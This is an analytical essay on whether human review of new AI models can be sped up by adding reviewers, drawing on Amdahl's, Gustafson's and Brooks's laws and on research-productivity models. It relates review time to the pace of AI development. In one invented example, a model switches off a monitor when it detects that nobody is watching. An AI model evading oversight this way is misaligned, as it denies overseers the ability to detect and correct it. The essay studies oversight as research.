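# Serial limits on human comprehension, and whether the work of overseeing AI can be divided

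## The question and the terms it needs

Oversight of an AI system is the work of examining it and then deciding whether its developer may train it further, release it, or use it to build a successor. A reviewer is any person who takes part in that work. If people must understand each new system before the next one exists, the pace of AI development depends on how long understanding takes and whether adding reviewers would shorten it. Software managers, computer designers and sociologists of science all faced versions of the second question before anyone raised it about AI.

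Suppose a laboratory finishes training a new model, a large neural network of the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, and gives it to ten reviewers. Some read the documentation, the account of the training data, and the logs of what the model did while staff were using it. Others run tests, either standard examinations with a score or open-ended attempts to provoke bad behaviour. A few probe the internals, tracing the computations inside the network that produce a given answer. Somebody then has to combine the findings before the reviewers decide. A strange log entry, a failed test and an odd internal pattern may or may not share a cause, and the decision may depend on whether they do. If the laboratory gave the same model to a thousand reviewers instead, it is far from obvious that they would finish a hundred times sooner.

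Proposals for this sort of review already exist. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants developers to host outside evaluators with employee-like access. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* (2026), the evaluators would examine safety practices, incidents, finished models and the training processes behind them. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) describe the most expansive auditing scheme they know of. Its upper levels require engagements that last months or longer.

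### Latency, throughput and speed-up

Latency is the time from receiving one new system to understanding it well enough to decide. Throughput is the number of systems, or of changes to a system, that reviewers get through in a given period. Adding reviewers can raise throughput without reducing latency. If a team of ten reviewers needs six months for one model, a hundred such teams, each with a different model, will review 200 models a year. That is a hundred times the throughput of one team, but each model still takes six months to review.

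Speed-up is the time one reviewer would need divided by the time N reviewers need, or L(1)/L(N), where L(N) is the latency with N reviewers. For a frontier model, L(1) is hypothetical because nobody would give the whole job to one person, so in practice the informative comparison is between a small team and a large one. The standard of "well enough" also has to stay fixed, because any team can decide sooner by lowering it.

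The question is how L(N) changes as N grows. It may fall as 1/N, so that a thousand reviewers finish in just under two days what took ten reviewers six months. It may fall for a while and then level off at a minimum. Or it may rise, once adding a person takes up more of the others' time than it saves.

Economists who model research have a formula for intermediate cases. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) sets out the standard version, in which the rate of progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power λ. When λ is below 1, researchers duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way, which the literature calls the stepping-on-toes effect. If review obeyed the same formula with λ at one half (a value chosen only for the arithmetic), a hundred times as many reviewers would work ten times as fast, and the six months would become about 18 days.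 That is a small gain for 990 extra people, but latency would still approach zero as more reviewers were added.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks this feature of the formula is implausible. His example is a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. It cannot do so in ten minutes, however many engineers it employs, because they must identify, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds, and "no headcount can eliminate the time needed for these sequential steps". In his model, the limit is set by whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology, his term for the means of dividing their work, coordinating it and combining the results. Trammell writes about research, so applying his argument to review needs some care. But reviewing a new model resembles research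 in the relevant respect, because the reviewers do not know at the outset which experiment will explain what they see.

### From latency to pace

If people must understand each system before anyone builds the next, the interval between generations cannot be shorter than the latency. A latency that never falls below six months allows at most two generations a year, however many reviewers there are. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that training runs can currently take three months or more. If each generation takes three months of training and then six months of review, with no overlap, four generations take three years. If review took only two days, training would account for nearly all of the interval, and adding reviewers would shorten it very little.

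Higher throughput cannot make up for high latency here. A laboratory with one newest model has no use for the other ninety-nine teams if it must wait for the verdict on that model before starting on its successor.

Ord gives the general form of this limit. He defines the generation time as the time it takes to get from one AI system to the improved system it helps to build. If that time never drops below some minimum, capability can grow no faster than it would if every generation took exactly the minimum. It therefore cannot become infinite by a finite date, as some of the simpler models of AI improving itself predict. But growth can still be very fast, because the minimum does not limit how much capability each generation adds. In one of Ord's examples, every generation adds the square of the current capability. Starting from 1 in arbitrary units, capability grows to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806,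 which takes two years at two generations a year. Larger steps may also give reviewers more to understand each time, so a latency measured on today's models might not hold for later ones.

Policy proposals have recently begun to link review time to the pace of development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that developers should slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turned this into principles for legislation. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a developer would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a markedly more capable model to improve the next generation, and the regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, during which the new model may still be used for safety and security research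 if the company has found it safe for internal use. The wait gives human researchers time to study the model. Because it is only a minimum, and does not ban starting the successor by other means, it does not directly set the number of generations a year. Whether 60 days is long enough, and how much it would help to hire more people to study the model in that time, both depend on L(N).

All of this assumes that somebody enforces the condition, because latency only delays a developer that waits for people to understand a system.

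### Three aims

Reviewers may be looking for faults, checking claims or trying to understand the system, and there is little reason to expect the same curve for all three tasks.

A fault is a specific thing that is wrong, such as a prompt that gets the model to give instructions for making weapons, or a code change that switches off a monitor. Only one reviewer needs to find it, and the others don't need to know how it was found. Reviewers can search in parallel, so finding faults seems to be the easiest part of oversight to divide. However, a thousand people with the same training and tools may all miss the same fault.

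Verification means establishing that a stated claim about a system is correct, for example that a model refuses a certain kind of request at least 99 times in 100. Somebody has to state the claim before it can be checked. Checking it can take much less work than arriving at it did, and the checker often doesn't need to know why the claim is true.

Understanding a system means knowing why it behaves as it does, well enough to predict what it will do in untested cases. A team could find a hundred faults and verify fifty claims and still be unable to predict how the system will behave in a setting that work didn't cover.

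Researchers disagree about how much understanding oversight requires. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI research as the extent to which people understand the process and exercise informed control over it. Bodkin and colleagues hold that approving AI-written work without comprehending it is "meaningless". They propose audits in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it aloud, without AI assistance, and development of that piece stops if they cannot. The contributors must know the design, the implementation and the process thoroughly, but the auditors do not expect them to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry in general can explain. This limit is sensible given the state of the science, but it means that a team could pass even if neither they nor the auditors understood the hardest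 part of the model.

As a second concession, Bodkin and colleagues say it is unreasonable to demand that one named person answer for every aspect of a contribution. They ask only that the team can do so collectively. If understanding can be divided among a team in this way, a large review may be able to work in parallel, but it may not if one person has to understand how all the parts interact.

### The two positions

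Those who expect little from extra reviewers argue first that the order of the work limits how much they can help. The result of one test determines which test is worth running next, so a second team cannot run that next test until the first has reported. Amdahl's law, a result from computer engineering, implies that such sequential work limits the possible speed-up. People who join late must also learn the system from those who could otherwise be studying it, which is the core of Brooks's law on late software projects. Reviewers must also combine their separate findings into one judgement, which gets harder as their number grows. Each reviewer has ordinary human limits too. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, cites people's reliance on rules of thumb and their poor vigilance over long periods of passive monitoring, and adds that systems of several interacting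 models behave in ways that are difficult to interpret. The problem may also go beyond organisation. Some AI safety researchers have long argued that their field is shorter of concepts than of people, and without the right concept a thousand people are no closer to an explanation than ten. On this view, latency has a minimum, which may be high, and a society that wants to understand its AI systems has to build them more slowly.

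The opposing view starts from the fact that nobody understands a whole airliner or a whole operating system, yet people oversee both by dividing the system among specialists and fixing what each part must guarantee to the others. Reviewing a model largely involves separate tests and searches that can run at the same time. AI systems are also easier to study than human organisations in some ways. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that AI systems leave extensive logs and intermediate outputs, and that AI agents can be monitored continuously, which people would not tolerate. No floor is permanent, either. By Trammell's own argument, better tools for dividing and recombining work increase the number of people who can usefully take part, and his factory could test changes in parallel if it had an accurate enough simulator. There is even some evidence from AI research that λ is not small.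 Chan, Winter and colleagues average the central estimates for three subfields and get 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. On this view, oversight is slow mostly because it has too few people and poor tools, and money can buy more people and better tools.

The figure of 1.40 is weaker evidence than it seems, because it measures research output rather than review. The same paper also warns that growth in computing power over the same years may have inflated the estimated returns. The argument about tools is harder to dismiss. In Trammell's account, there is a ceiling at any given moment but it moves as tools improve, which supports both sides. Much of the disagreement is about how large the minimum latency is now and how quickly anyone can reduce it.

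### Why the question is live in 2026

AI systems now do much of the work of building AI systems. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. They are a fairer measure of how much there is to read. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude produces it. This is first a problem of throughput, and Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does.

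In their September paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, warn that as people take a smaller part in AI research, they could lose "both the opportunities and expertise needed to identify and fix problems". Someone who no longer builds systems has fewer chances to notice problems and, in time, knows less about what to look for. More reading time would not fix this. The loss would affect every term in the question. Fewer people would qualify as reviewers, and each would need longer. Chan and colleagues add that reliable oversight by AI systems is still an unsolved problem. They suggest that governments consider requiring independent third parties to evaluate AI systems before companies deploy them internally, which would put a review inside the development loop.

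They also estimate that this loop would raise the pace of progress tenfold in about a year and a half if AI came to do all of AI research, the returns to research effort stayed at their central historical estimates and no other bottleneck appeared. A six-month review would then span five years of progress at today's pace. The estimate is fragile, because for two of the three subfields behind it, the 90% intervals include values at which progress would slow down instead. Meanwhile, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluation organisation METR, that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

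There is little evidence on the shape of L(N). *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a mathematical model of a race between AI capabilities and oversight, gives oversight research separate parameters for its returns to labour and the rate at which its problems get harder, and suggests measuring both alongside the budget. Trammell says the parallelizability of research in general has barely been studied. He proposes giving larger and larger populations of AI agents one well-defined problem for a fixed period to find the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in the way. The same experiment could be run with human reviewers and a single model, but it would cost much more.

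## Steps that must wait for one another

The simplest argument that L(N) has a lower bound comes from computer engineering. In the 1960s engineers disagreed about whether many processors working together could replace one fast one. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, argued at a conference in 1967 that the part of a program that has to run in sequence would limit the gain from adding processors. The algebra takes two lines and applies to people as well as to processors.

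### Amdahl's law

Let one reviewer need T days for a whole review. A share p of the work consists of pieces that different people can do at the same time. The rest, 1−p, is the serial fraction, where each step has to wait for the one before. With N reviewers the serial part still takes (1−p)T days, while the separable part takes pT/N. The latency is the sum of the two, and dividing T by that sum gives the speed-up:

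S(N) = 1/((1−p) + p/N)

As N grows, p/N shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1−p).

If a review takes 1,000 person-days and 100 of them must be done in sequence, p is 0.9. Ten reviewers need 190 days, 100 for the sequential work and 90 for the rest. A hundred reviewers need 109 days, and a thousand need just under 101. Going from ten reviewers to a hundred therefore saves 81 days, while adding the next 900 saves about eight. No number of reviewers can finish in less than 100 days, so the speed-up can never exceed 10. Nine reviewers are enough for a speed-up of 5.

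The answer depends heavily on the serial fraction. If the chain were only 10 days long, a hundred reviewers would finish in about 20 days, and the ceiling on speedup would be 100. If it were 300 days long, they would need 307 days, and the ceiling would be 3.3. The formula leaves out the time reviewers spend coordinating, so it gives the best case for a real team.

The same algebra applies to faster tools. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, uses it to analyze AI in science. If AI does 40% of the work 90 times faster, the whole job goes only about 65% faster. Duraisamy calls the analysis simplistic because it assumes that the bottlenecks don't change, and the same objection applies to review.

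### The longest chain

The tasks in a real review usually look more like a network, in which some need the results of several others, than like one chain and one pile of separate tasks. Suppose a review has W one-day tasks, and its critical path, the longest chain of tasks in which each waits for the one before, has D of them. N reviewers will need at least D days or W/N days, whichever is longer.

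Richard Brent, a mathematician, proved an upper limit in 1974. Sort the tasks into D rounds, so that every task depends only on tasks in earlier rounds. If a round contains m tasks, N reviewers clear it in m/N days, rounded up to a whole number, which is at most (m + N − 1)/N. Adding up the D rounds gives

L(N) ≤ D + (W − D)/N

With W at 1,000 and D at 100, the limit is 190 days for ten reviewers and 109 for a hundred, as in Amdahl's law. Here, though, these are the longest times a sensibly organised team should need. If one person follows the chain for 100 days while nine others do the 900 days of separate work, all ten finish in 100 days. In Amdahl's law, the nine wait until the chain is complete. The same review can therefore take ten people between 100 and 190 days, depending on how much of the other work can overlap with the chain. When all of it can, ten people are enough to reach the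 100-day minimum, so adding an eleventh saves no time.

### Chains in a real review

In this example, whose durations are invented, a reviewer finds a logged session in which the model switched off a monitor. She spends three days reproducing it, then five days varying the conditions to see whether it happens only when the model has signs that nobody is watching. It does, so a colleague spends ten days looking for the internal computation responsible. The developer then takes 20 days to retrain the model to remove the behaviour. Because the retraining may have changed something else, the reviewers spend another ten days repeating their tests. The whole process takes 48 days, and a larger team would shorten few of the steps.

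The steps in this chain must wait for one another for different reasons. Retraining is slow because some of its calculations must wait for earlier ones, a limit Trammell calls the serial depth of experiments. More computers allow more training runs side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each run. Similarly, testing what an AI agent does over a week of continuous work takes a week unless somebody can run the agent faster.

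When one finding prompts the next test, the delay comes from not knowing which test to run. Extra people can help by guessing ahead. If each result could lead to any of four next tests, a team could run the current test and all four successors at once, completing two steps in the time of one with five tests. Completing three steps at once takes 21 tests, and ten steps take about 350,000. The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of steps combined, and the team must be able to list the possible next tests in advance. Trammell makes the same point with an extreme case. If every parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model were a single bit, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. Just storing them all would take a structure so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

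Engineers can work on five faults at the same time, but if all five fixes change the same network, somebody has to retest it with all the fixes combined.

Some steps have to wait for others only because of a rule. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that American drug regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. One possible reason was a requirement to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Shortening that notice period would have required changing the rule rather than hiring more people.

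### Rival curves

In 1988 John Gustafson, another computer scientist, objected that people with more processors usually run a bigger problem in the same time rather than the old problem faster. Sun and Ni (1992), in *Scalable problems and memory bounded speedup*, call the two measures fixed-time and fixed-size speed-up. Under Gustafson's law, if the serial part takes a share s of the elapsed time, N workers do s + (1−s)N times as much work as one person would in that time.

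A hundred reviewers given the 190 days that ten needed would still spend 100 days on the chain. In the other 90, they would do 9,000 person-days of separate tests instead of 900. One person would need 9,100 days for all this work, so the speed-up is nearly 48, far above Amdahl's ceiling of 10. Both figures are correct. The larger team runs ten times as many separate tests but reaches its decision on the same day.

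Gustafson's law is therefore the more useful of the two when a rule fixes the length of the review, as Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would. Extra reviewers then make the examination more thorough, but they cannot fit a 100-day chain of steps into 60 days. A more thorough examination may even lengthen the chain, because it turns up more things to follow up. If follow-up times are exponentially distributed with an average of 20 days, the longest of ten follow-ups takes about 59 days on average, and the longest of a hundred about 104.

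In the power law used in growth economics, N reviewers work N^λ times as fast as one. When λ is below 1, each added reviewer increases the speed by less than the one before, but the total speedup has no upper limit. The table shows how many days the 1,000-day review would take under this law and under Amdahl's law.

| Reviewers | Amdahl, 100-day chain | Power law, λ = 0.5 | Power law, λ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
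| 2 | 550 | 707 | 563 |
| 4 | 325 | 500 | 316 |
| 10 | 190 | 316 | 148 |
| 100 | 109 | 100 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 101 | 32 | 3 |

With λ at one half, the two formulas agree exactly at 81 reviewers and are still close at 100. At 1,000, one gives a month and the other more than three months. Someone who knew only the result for 100 reviewers could not tell which formula described the team.

Results from small teams are no better. The last column shows a power law that stays within 3% of Amdahl's figures for two and four reviewers, a difference too small to measure in practice. Yet it predicts that a hundred people will finish five times as fast as Amdahl's law allows. Software engineers have met this problem. McCormick, in *ParallelizationLimitations*, quotes an interview with the developers of Photoshop, which scaled well on two and four processors but much less well on eight or more. This was partly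 because the processors competed for access to memory, which had not mattered when there were fewer of them.

We can tell the curves apart by measuring the speed-up of the same review at several team sizes. In 1990 Alan Karp and Horace Flatt proposed calculating the serial fraction from a measured speed-up S as (1/S − 1/N)/(1 − 1/N). Under Amdahl's law the result is the same for every N, whereas under the power law with λ at one half it falls from 24% at ten reviewers to 9% at a hundred and 3% at a thousand.

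The curves also have different causes. λ can be below 1 partly because people choose the same projects. Firms do this in the growth model in *Coordination frictions and economic growth* (Gabrovski, 2022), and some innovations never happen because no firm picks them. If a hundred reviewers each chose at random among a hundred leads, about 37 leads would get no attention. A shared list of who is working on what would prevent most of that waste, but it would not remove the delay when one test has to wait for another.

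Published estimates of research productivity rarely isolate λ. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses the ratio r = λ/β, where β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, and stresses that good estimates for frontier AI are hard to obtain. In its simple model, where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power, progress keeps accelerating when r is above 1. Chan and colleagues report an average of 1.40 for three subfields. This appears to be such a ratio, since they use it to ask whether progress would speed up or slow down. If so, it does not show that λ is high, because a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.36 gives about the same ratio. With that λ, doubling the number of researchers would raise the rate of progress by only about 41%.

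### A ceiling that tools can raise

Trammell's theory combines the power law with a ceiling. He reasons that a manufacturer who doubles every input can at least do the same thing twice and get twice the output, while two research teams that do the same work make only one discovery between them, so extra researchers are of little use without parallelization technology. His example of such technology is Anthropic's work on teams of AI agents, which lets a single project make good use of more computing power at once.

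The standard models have no such limit. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, for instance, models only the balance between the feedback from AI systems that improve AI and the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. If we add Trammell's limit to the review example, with λ at one half and tools that can handle at most 100 people, latency falls to 100 days, following the power law, and then stays there.

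What happens after AI takes over AI research then depends on how fast those tools improve. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If they improve at least as fast as the supply of effective researchers, the standard models are right and progress can explode.
- If they improve faster than technology in general but more slowly than the supply of researchers, progress still explodes, only later.
- If they improve just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate does not go on rising.

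These cases concern research by AI systems, whose numbers can grow much faster than those of human reviewers. The ceiling still applies to human review, because the number of people who can usefully examine one model at the same time must also be finite. Trammell thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers usually mattered more than a shortage of parallelization technology. If the same is true of review, small review teams are probably still on the falling part of the curve, where hiring helps.

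Review differs from research in two ways that affect the comparison. First, duplicated work is nearly worthless in research but has some value in review, because a second reviewer who repeats a test may catch an error in the first result. Second, Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together once they are AI agents, because new agents can start with the same knowledge and share their records without years of training. Human reviewers would not get this jump, so automation could raise the limit on building AI systems well above the limit on understanding them.

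His proposed experiment with growing populations of agents would use a problem such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. The fixed period helps to separate the effects of crowding from the slowdown that occurs over a long project as the easy improvements run out. Repeating the trial with better coordination tools would show how far the limit moves. In the paper behind the report, he also suggests studying the history of NanoGPT improvements. If the improvements work independently of one another, different people could have found them at the same time, but if each works only in combination with earlier ones, people probably had to find them in order. Existing reports of AI contributions to the NanoGPT contest cannot replace the experiment because, as METR (2026) notes, they over-represent successes and are hard to compare with human effort.

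### The novelty bottleneck

In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) asks how much human effort remains when AI agents carry out most of a task. The task consists of E small decisions. A fraction ν of them are novel, meaning the agent cannot infer what the person wants. Human effort consists of specifying what to do, verifying the output, correcting errors, and breaking the task into pieces an agent can handle.

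The work of specification is νE, because somebody has to settle each novel decision. Verification takes at least a fixed share of E, because the output grows with the task. Correction is needed because an agent's small errors accumulate like a random walk. Its distance from the intended course grows with the square root of the number of steps. If the typical error per step is σ, a person has to intervene about every δ²/σ² steps to keep that distance below a tolerance δ, so the number of interventions is proportional to E. Decomposition takes a similar amount of work, so the total is a constant times E.

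The result depends on five assumptions:

- The decisions are roughly independent, and each needs a similar amount of instruction.
- Every decision is either novel or routine, and the novel share stays constant.
- Verification means inspecting a share of the output.
- People know what they want before the work starts.
- The agent does not learn during the task.

Liang calls the linear result "essentially bookkeeping", since the sum of four terms that each grow in proportion to E must also grow in proportion to E. The simulations cannot strengthen this result, because they draw independent decisions with fixed chances of needing human attention. When Liang fits a power of E to the resulting effort, the exponents fall between 0.999 and 1.004, but an exponent far from 1 would have meant a mistake in the program. Liang also cites studies in which AI tools brought developers little or no gain,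 and explains the most careful of them by saying that the tasks must have been novel for the AI, although none of those studies measured the novel fraction.

It also follows that better agents reduce the effort per decision without changing how total effort grows with the size of the task, until they need no help and total effort drops to a constant. Liang calls this the prediction most likely to be wrong. If one general instruction settles many decisions, or if the agent learns as it goes, effort could grow more slowly than the task. Automated tests or machine-checked proofs could make verification take almost no effort.

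In the model for teams, n people share the human work, and coordinating them adds time that rises with n. The total time is cE/n + kn, where c is the human effort per decision and k is the time that coordination and integration add per person. The time is shortest, at 2√(cEk), when n is √(cE/k). Without AI, a task of 5,000 decisions takes a team of 100 people 100 units of time. A task four times as large takes only twice as long with twice the people, so total effort grows in proportion to the task.

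Liang presents novelty as a serial component like the one in Amdahl's law, but the formula for teams splits all the human work among the n people and has no serial term. If people had to do a tenth of the 5,000 units in sequence, the shortest time would be about 595 units instead of 100, and it would grow almost in proportion to the task. The favourable result for teams depends on people being able to share out human judgement, which contradicts the comparison with Amdahl's law.

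Work that only people can do and work that has to happen in order are easy to confuse because both limit what automation can achieve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a ceiling on research capacity of L/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)), where L is human labour, α is the share of tasks that machines can do, and σ here measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is zero, the formula reduces to L/(1−α), the same form as Amdahl's ceiling. Hiring more people raises this ceiling by increasing L, but it does not raise the limit set by a chain of dependent tests.

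The ceiling in the formula also depends heavily on substitution. With α at 0.9, it is ten times L when σ is zero and a hundred times L when σ is one half. This suggests that the limit on review would be much less strict if many separate tests could partly make up for an investigation that has to proceed in order. That seems plausible for finding faults, but less so for understanding why they occur.

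Liang also concludes that the optimal team size falls as agents improve, because each person produces more that the others have to integrate. In the worked example, it falls from 100 people to about 18. In Fourie's model, in *AI and the Research Team*, cheaper work also encourages laboratories to take on more, so team size can rise before it falls. Neither model includes reviewers, and the disagreement between them shows how much such predictions depend on what the modeller leaves out.

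The assumption of independent decisions matters most for oversight. If reviewers judge a system one behaviour at a time, twice as many behaviours will take about twice the effort. The effort should grow more slowly if they understand the system, because one correct explanation covers many cases that nobody has examined. Liang's result therefore applies better to inspection than to comprehension.

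### Where the chain comes from

All these limits apply to a given serial part, but much of that part may depend on the method used. One person who adds up 1,000 numbers performs 999 additions in a row. Five hundred people who add the numbers in pairs, then keep adding the results in pairs, finish in ten rounds. The number of additions is the same, but the critical path is about a hundred times shorter. Computer scientists have also shortened the critical paths of standard algorithms by stating more precisely which step needs which result, so that a calculation waits for one number instead of a whole table. A review in which every team waits for the previous team's full report may likewise be slower than necessary.

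For some problems there is probably no such shortcut. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Sudoku as an example. Several people could fill in many of the blanks in an easy puzzle at once, but in a hard one each blank depends on others, so extra people have little to do. The paper calls a problem parallel if it can be solved by a circuit whose width grows no faster than a power of the input size and whose depth grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of that size. It calls all other problems inherently serial. Most computer scientists believe that some problems one computer can solve in reasonable time are inherently serial, but nobody has proved it.

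Very simple systems seem to have this property. Rule 110 is a row of cells in which eight fixed rules determine each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. If the common belief is right, no general method can find a distant row much faster than computing the rows in between. Liu and colleagues point out that language models become able to solve serial problems when they reason step by step. So in the worst case, the only way to learn what a model will do at the end of a long task may be to let it carry out the task.

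That would put part of the chain in the system itself, but perhaps not a long part, since it lasts only as long as the run. Afterward, many people can read the log at the same time. In Rule 110, a separate person could check each row against the one above it. Liu and colleagues add that their claims concern the worst case, that people can often solve a serial problem approximately in parallel, and that a coarser question may need fewer steps. A reviewer usually wants to know whether a model's output stays within certain limits, and seldom needs the exact output.

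Reviewers can also begin earlier. The outside evaluators that Amodei wants would have access to the training process, so they could follow some leads before training ends. The chain of steps would be just as long, but less of it would remain once the model was ready.

Human thought looks like the hardest part to shorten. Liang observes that an AI system that thinks a hundred times faster than a person could do a year of sequential thinking in a few days. That would shorten the chain of steps in AI research without dividing the work, but human reviewers cannot speed up their own thinking in the same way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to a world where progress continues at its usual pace but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that rate, technology would change as much during 100 days of sequential human reasoning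 as it now does in 1,000 days.

A laboratory could estimate how much of its chain of dependent steps is due to its methods. For each test in a finished review, the staff would record which earlier results they needed to design it and how long each step took. D is the longest path through these records. The staff would then repeat the exercise on a comparable model after buying faster hardware or reorganising the work, and the change in D would show how much of the old chain was due to the old methods.

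## Learning a system and joining late

The order of the tests sets a minimum delay even for people who already know the system. Most reviewers of a new model have to learn it first, and teaching them takes time from people who could otherwise be reviewing. In 1975, Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, described how this affects teams. His argument depends on how fast one person learns.

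### One person's pace

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities, tests and risks. An average reader would need a little over five and a half hours to read a card with 200 pages of 400 words each (round figures). Everyone who wants to discuss the card has to read it, but they can all do so on the same day, so the reading adds little to the latency.

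A reviewer who read a model's logs for six hours every working day of a 60-day wait would get through about 3.7 million words. If the logs are longer than that, several people have to divide them up, so no single reviewer reads them all.

Reading for faults is slower than reading for content. A 2006 study of code review at Cisco found that reviewers caught fewer defects once they went faster than roughly 400 to 500 lines an hour. At 400 lines an hour, a change of 30,000 lines takes 75 hours. Reading a model's internals is slower still. Anthropic said in 2025 that its researchers needed a few hours to understand the computation they had traced for a single prompt, even one only tens of words long. At three hours each, a thousand prompts would take one person about a year and a half. A hundred people could finish in a week, but somebody would then have to work out what the thousand explanations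 imply about the model.

A general limit may lie behind these rates. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, while the senses deliver about a billion. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. They calculate the rate of behaviour by counting how many distinguishable outcomes a person can produce in a given time. A fast typist produces about 10 bits a second, typing ten characters a second in English, which is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. One champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded took 5.5 seconds to memorise one of about 2^65 possible arrangements, or nearly 12 bits a second. Listening to a talk comes to about 13 bits a second, and reading to between 28 and 45.

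Critics have questioned how much the figure covers. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told the *New York Times* that the rate would be far higher if it included the unconscious control of movement, although he found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight" (Zimmer, 2024). *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, explains that the measure counts only differences that change the outcome of a given task. For example, it counts which key someone presses but not how hard they press it.

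That makes the estimate a poor guide to understanding. A reviewer might spend months finding out why a model switched off its monitor, then need only a few hundred bits to write down the reason. The estimate does suggest that nobody can take in evidence much faster by trying harder. But the limit applies to each person separately, so ten readers can take in ten times as much as one. The limit affects latency mainly when one person has to take in everything.

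Learning also has to be spread over time, because people remember more when they divide the same hours of study among several sessions. In a 2008 study, Nicholas Cepeda and colleagues taught people obscure facts in two sessions and varied the gap between the sessions. For a test almost a year later, the best gap they tried was about three weeks. Facts are simpler than systems, but reviewers will probably forget more of their training if a manager squeezes two months of it into two weeks.

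Software projects offer the closest comparison for learning a large system. Minghui Zhou and Audris Mockus reported in 2010 that the number of tasks a new developer completed each month stopped rising after a few months in small and medium projects, and after up to twelve months in a large one. When they adjusted for the difficulty of the tasks, the number was still rising after three years. If learning a model took twelve months, a laboratory that produced two generations a year would replace the model twice before a newcomer was fluent in it.

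### Brooks's law

The title of Brooks's book, *The Mythical Man-Month*, refers to the mistake of treating people and months as interchangeable. They are interchangeable only if a task divides perfectly. *Brooks' Law Repealed?* (McConnell, 1999) repeats the book's illustration that ten people pick cotton ten times as fast as one, while nine women cannot have a baby faster than one. Most team projects fall between these extremes. The workers can divide the task but must keep one another informed, so each extra person helps less than the one before. If the parts affect one another in enough ways, as Brooks thought they did in software, the extra communication eventually outweighs the extra labour.

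He distinguished two kinds of extra work that come with adding people. Each newcomer needs training in the technology, the goals and the plan, and this work grows in proportion to the number of newcomers. Coordination, the working time people spend keeping one another informed and their work consistent, can grow faster. A team of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 people and 190 for 20. If every pair needed 15 minutes a week, each member of a ten-person team would spend just over two hours a week on coordination, and each member of a 161-person team would spend an entire 40-hour week on it.

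Brooks summed up the result as "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". He called this an oversimplification, and some arithmetic shows when it holds.

Suppose five newcomers join five reviewers partway through a review. The newcomers need eight weeks of training, during which they contribute nothing and take up half of the reviewers' time. The reviewers do 20 person-weeks of work in that period instead of 40, and afterwards the team completes 10 person-weeks of work each week instead of five. If 100 person-weeks of work remained when the newcomers arrived, the team finishes in 16 weeks, compared with 20 without them. If only 30 remained, it finishes in nine weeks, compared with six.

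If 60 person-weeks of work remain, the review takes 12 weeks with or without the newcomers. More generally, let R be the length of the training in weeks and h the share of one veteran's time that each newcomer takes up during it, here one half. Each newcomer takes hR person-weeks from the team during training and then contributes one person-week a week, so he or she has made up for the lost work R(1+h) weeks after joining. This period is the ramp-up.

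With these invented figures, adding newcomers would reduce the total work done during a 60-day wait. Five veterans without newcomers would complete about 43 person-weeks of review in that time, and the enlarged team only about 26. Over 90 days, the enlarged team would do slightly more, 69 person-weeks against 64. Better documentation or a recorded lecture course would reduce h, since one teacher could then serve many learners. But even if h fell to zero, newcomers would still take eight weeks to ramp up.

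Training also limits how quickly a team can grow. If each newcomer needs half of a veteran's time, five veterans can train at most ten people at once, so the team can at best triple every eight weeks. Growing from five reviewers to a thousand would take five rounds, or 40 weeks, even if everyone started teaching as soon as their own training ended. If each newcomer needed only 5% of a veteran's time (h = 0.05), two rounds would be enough.

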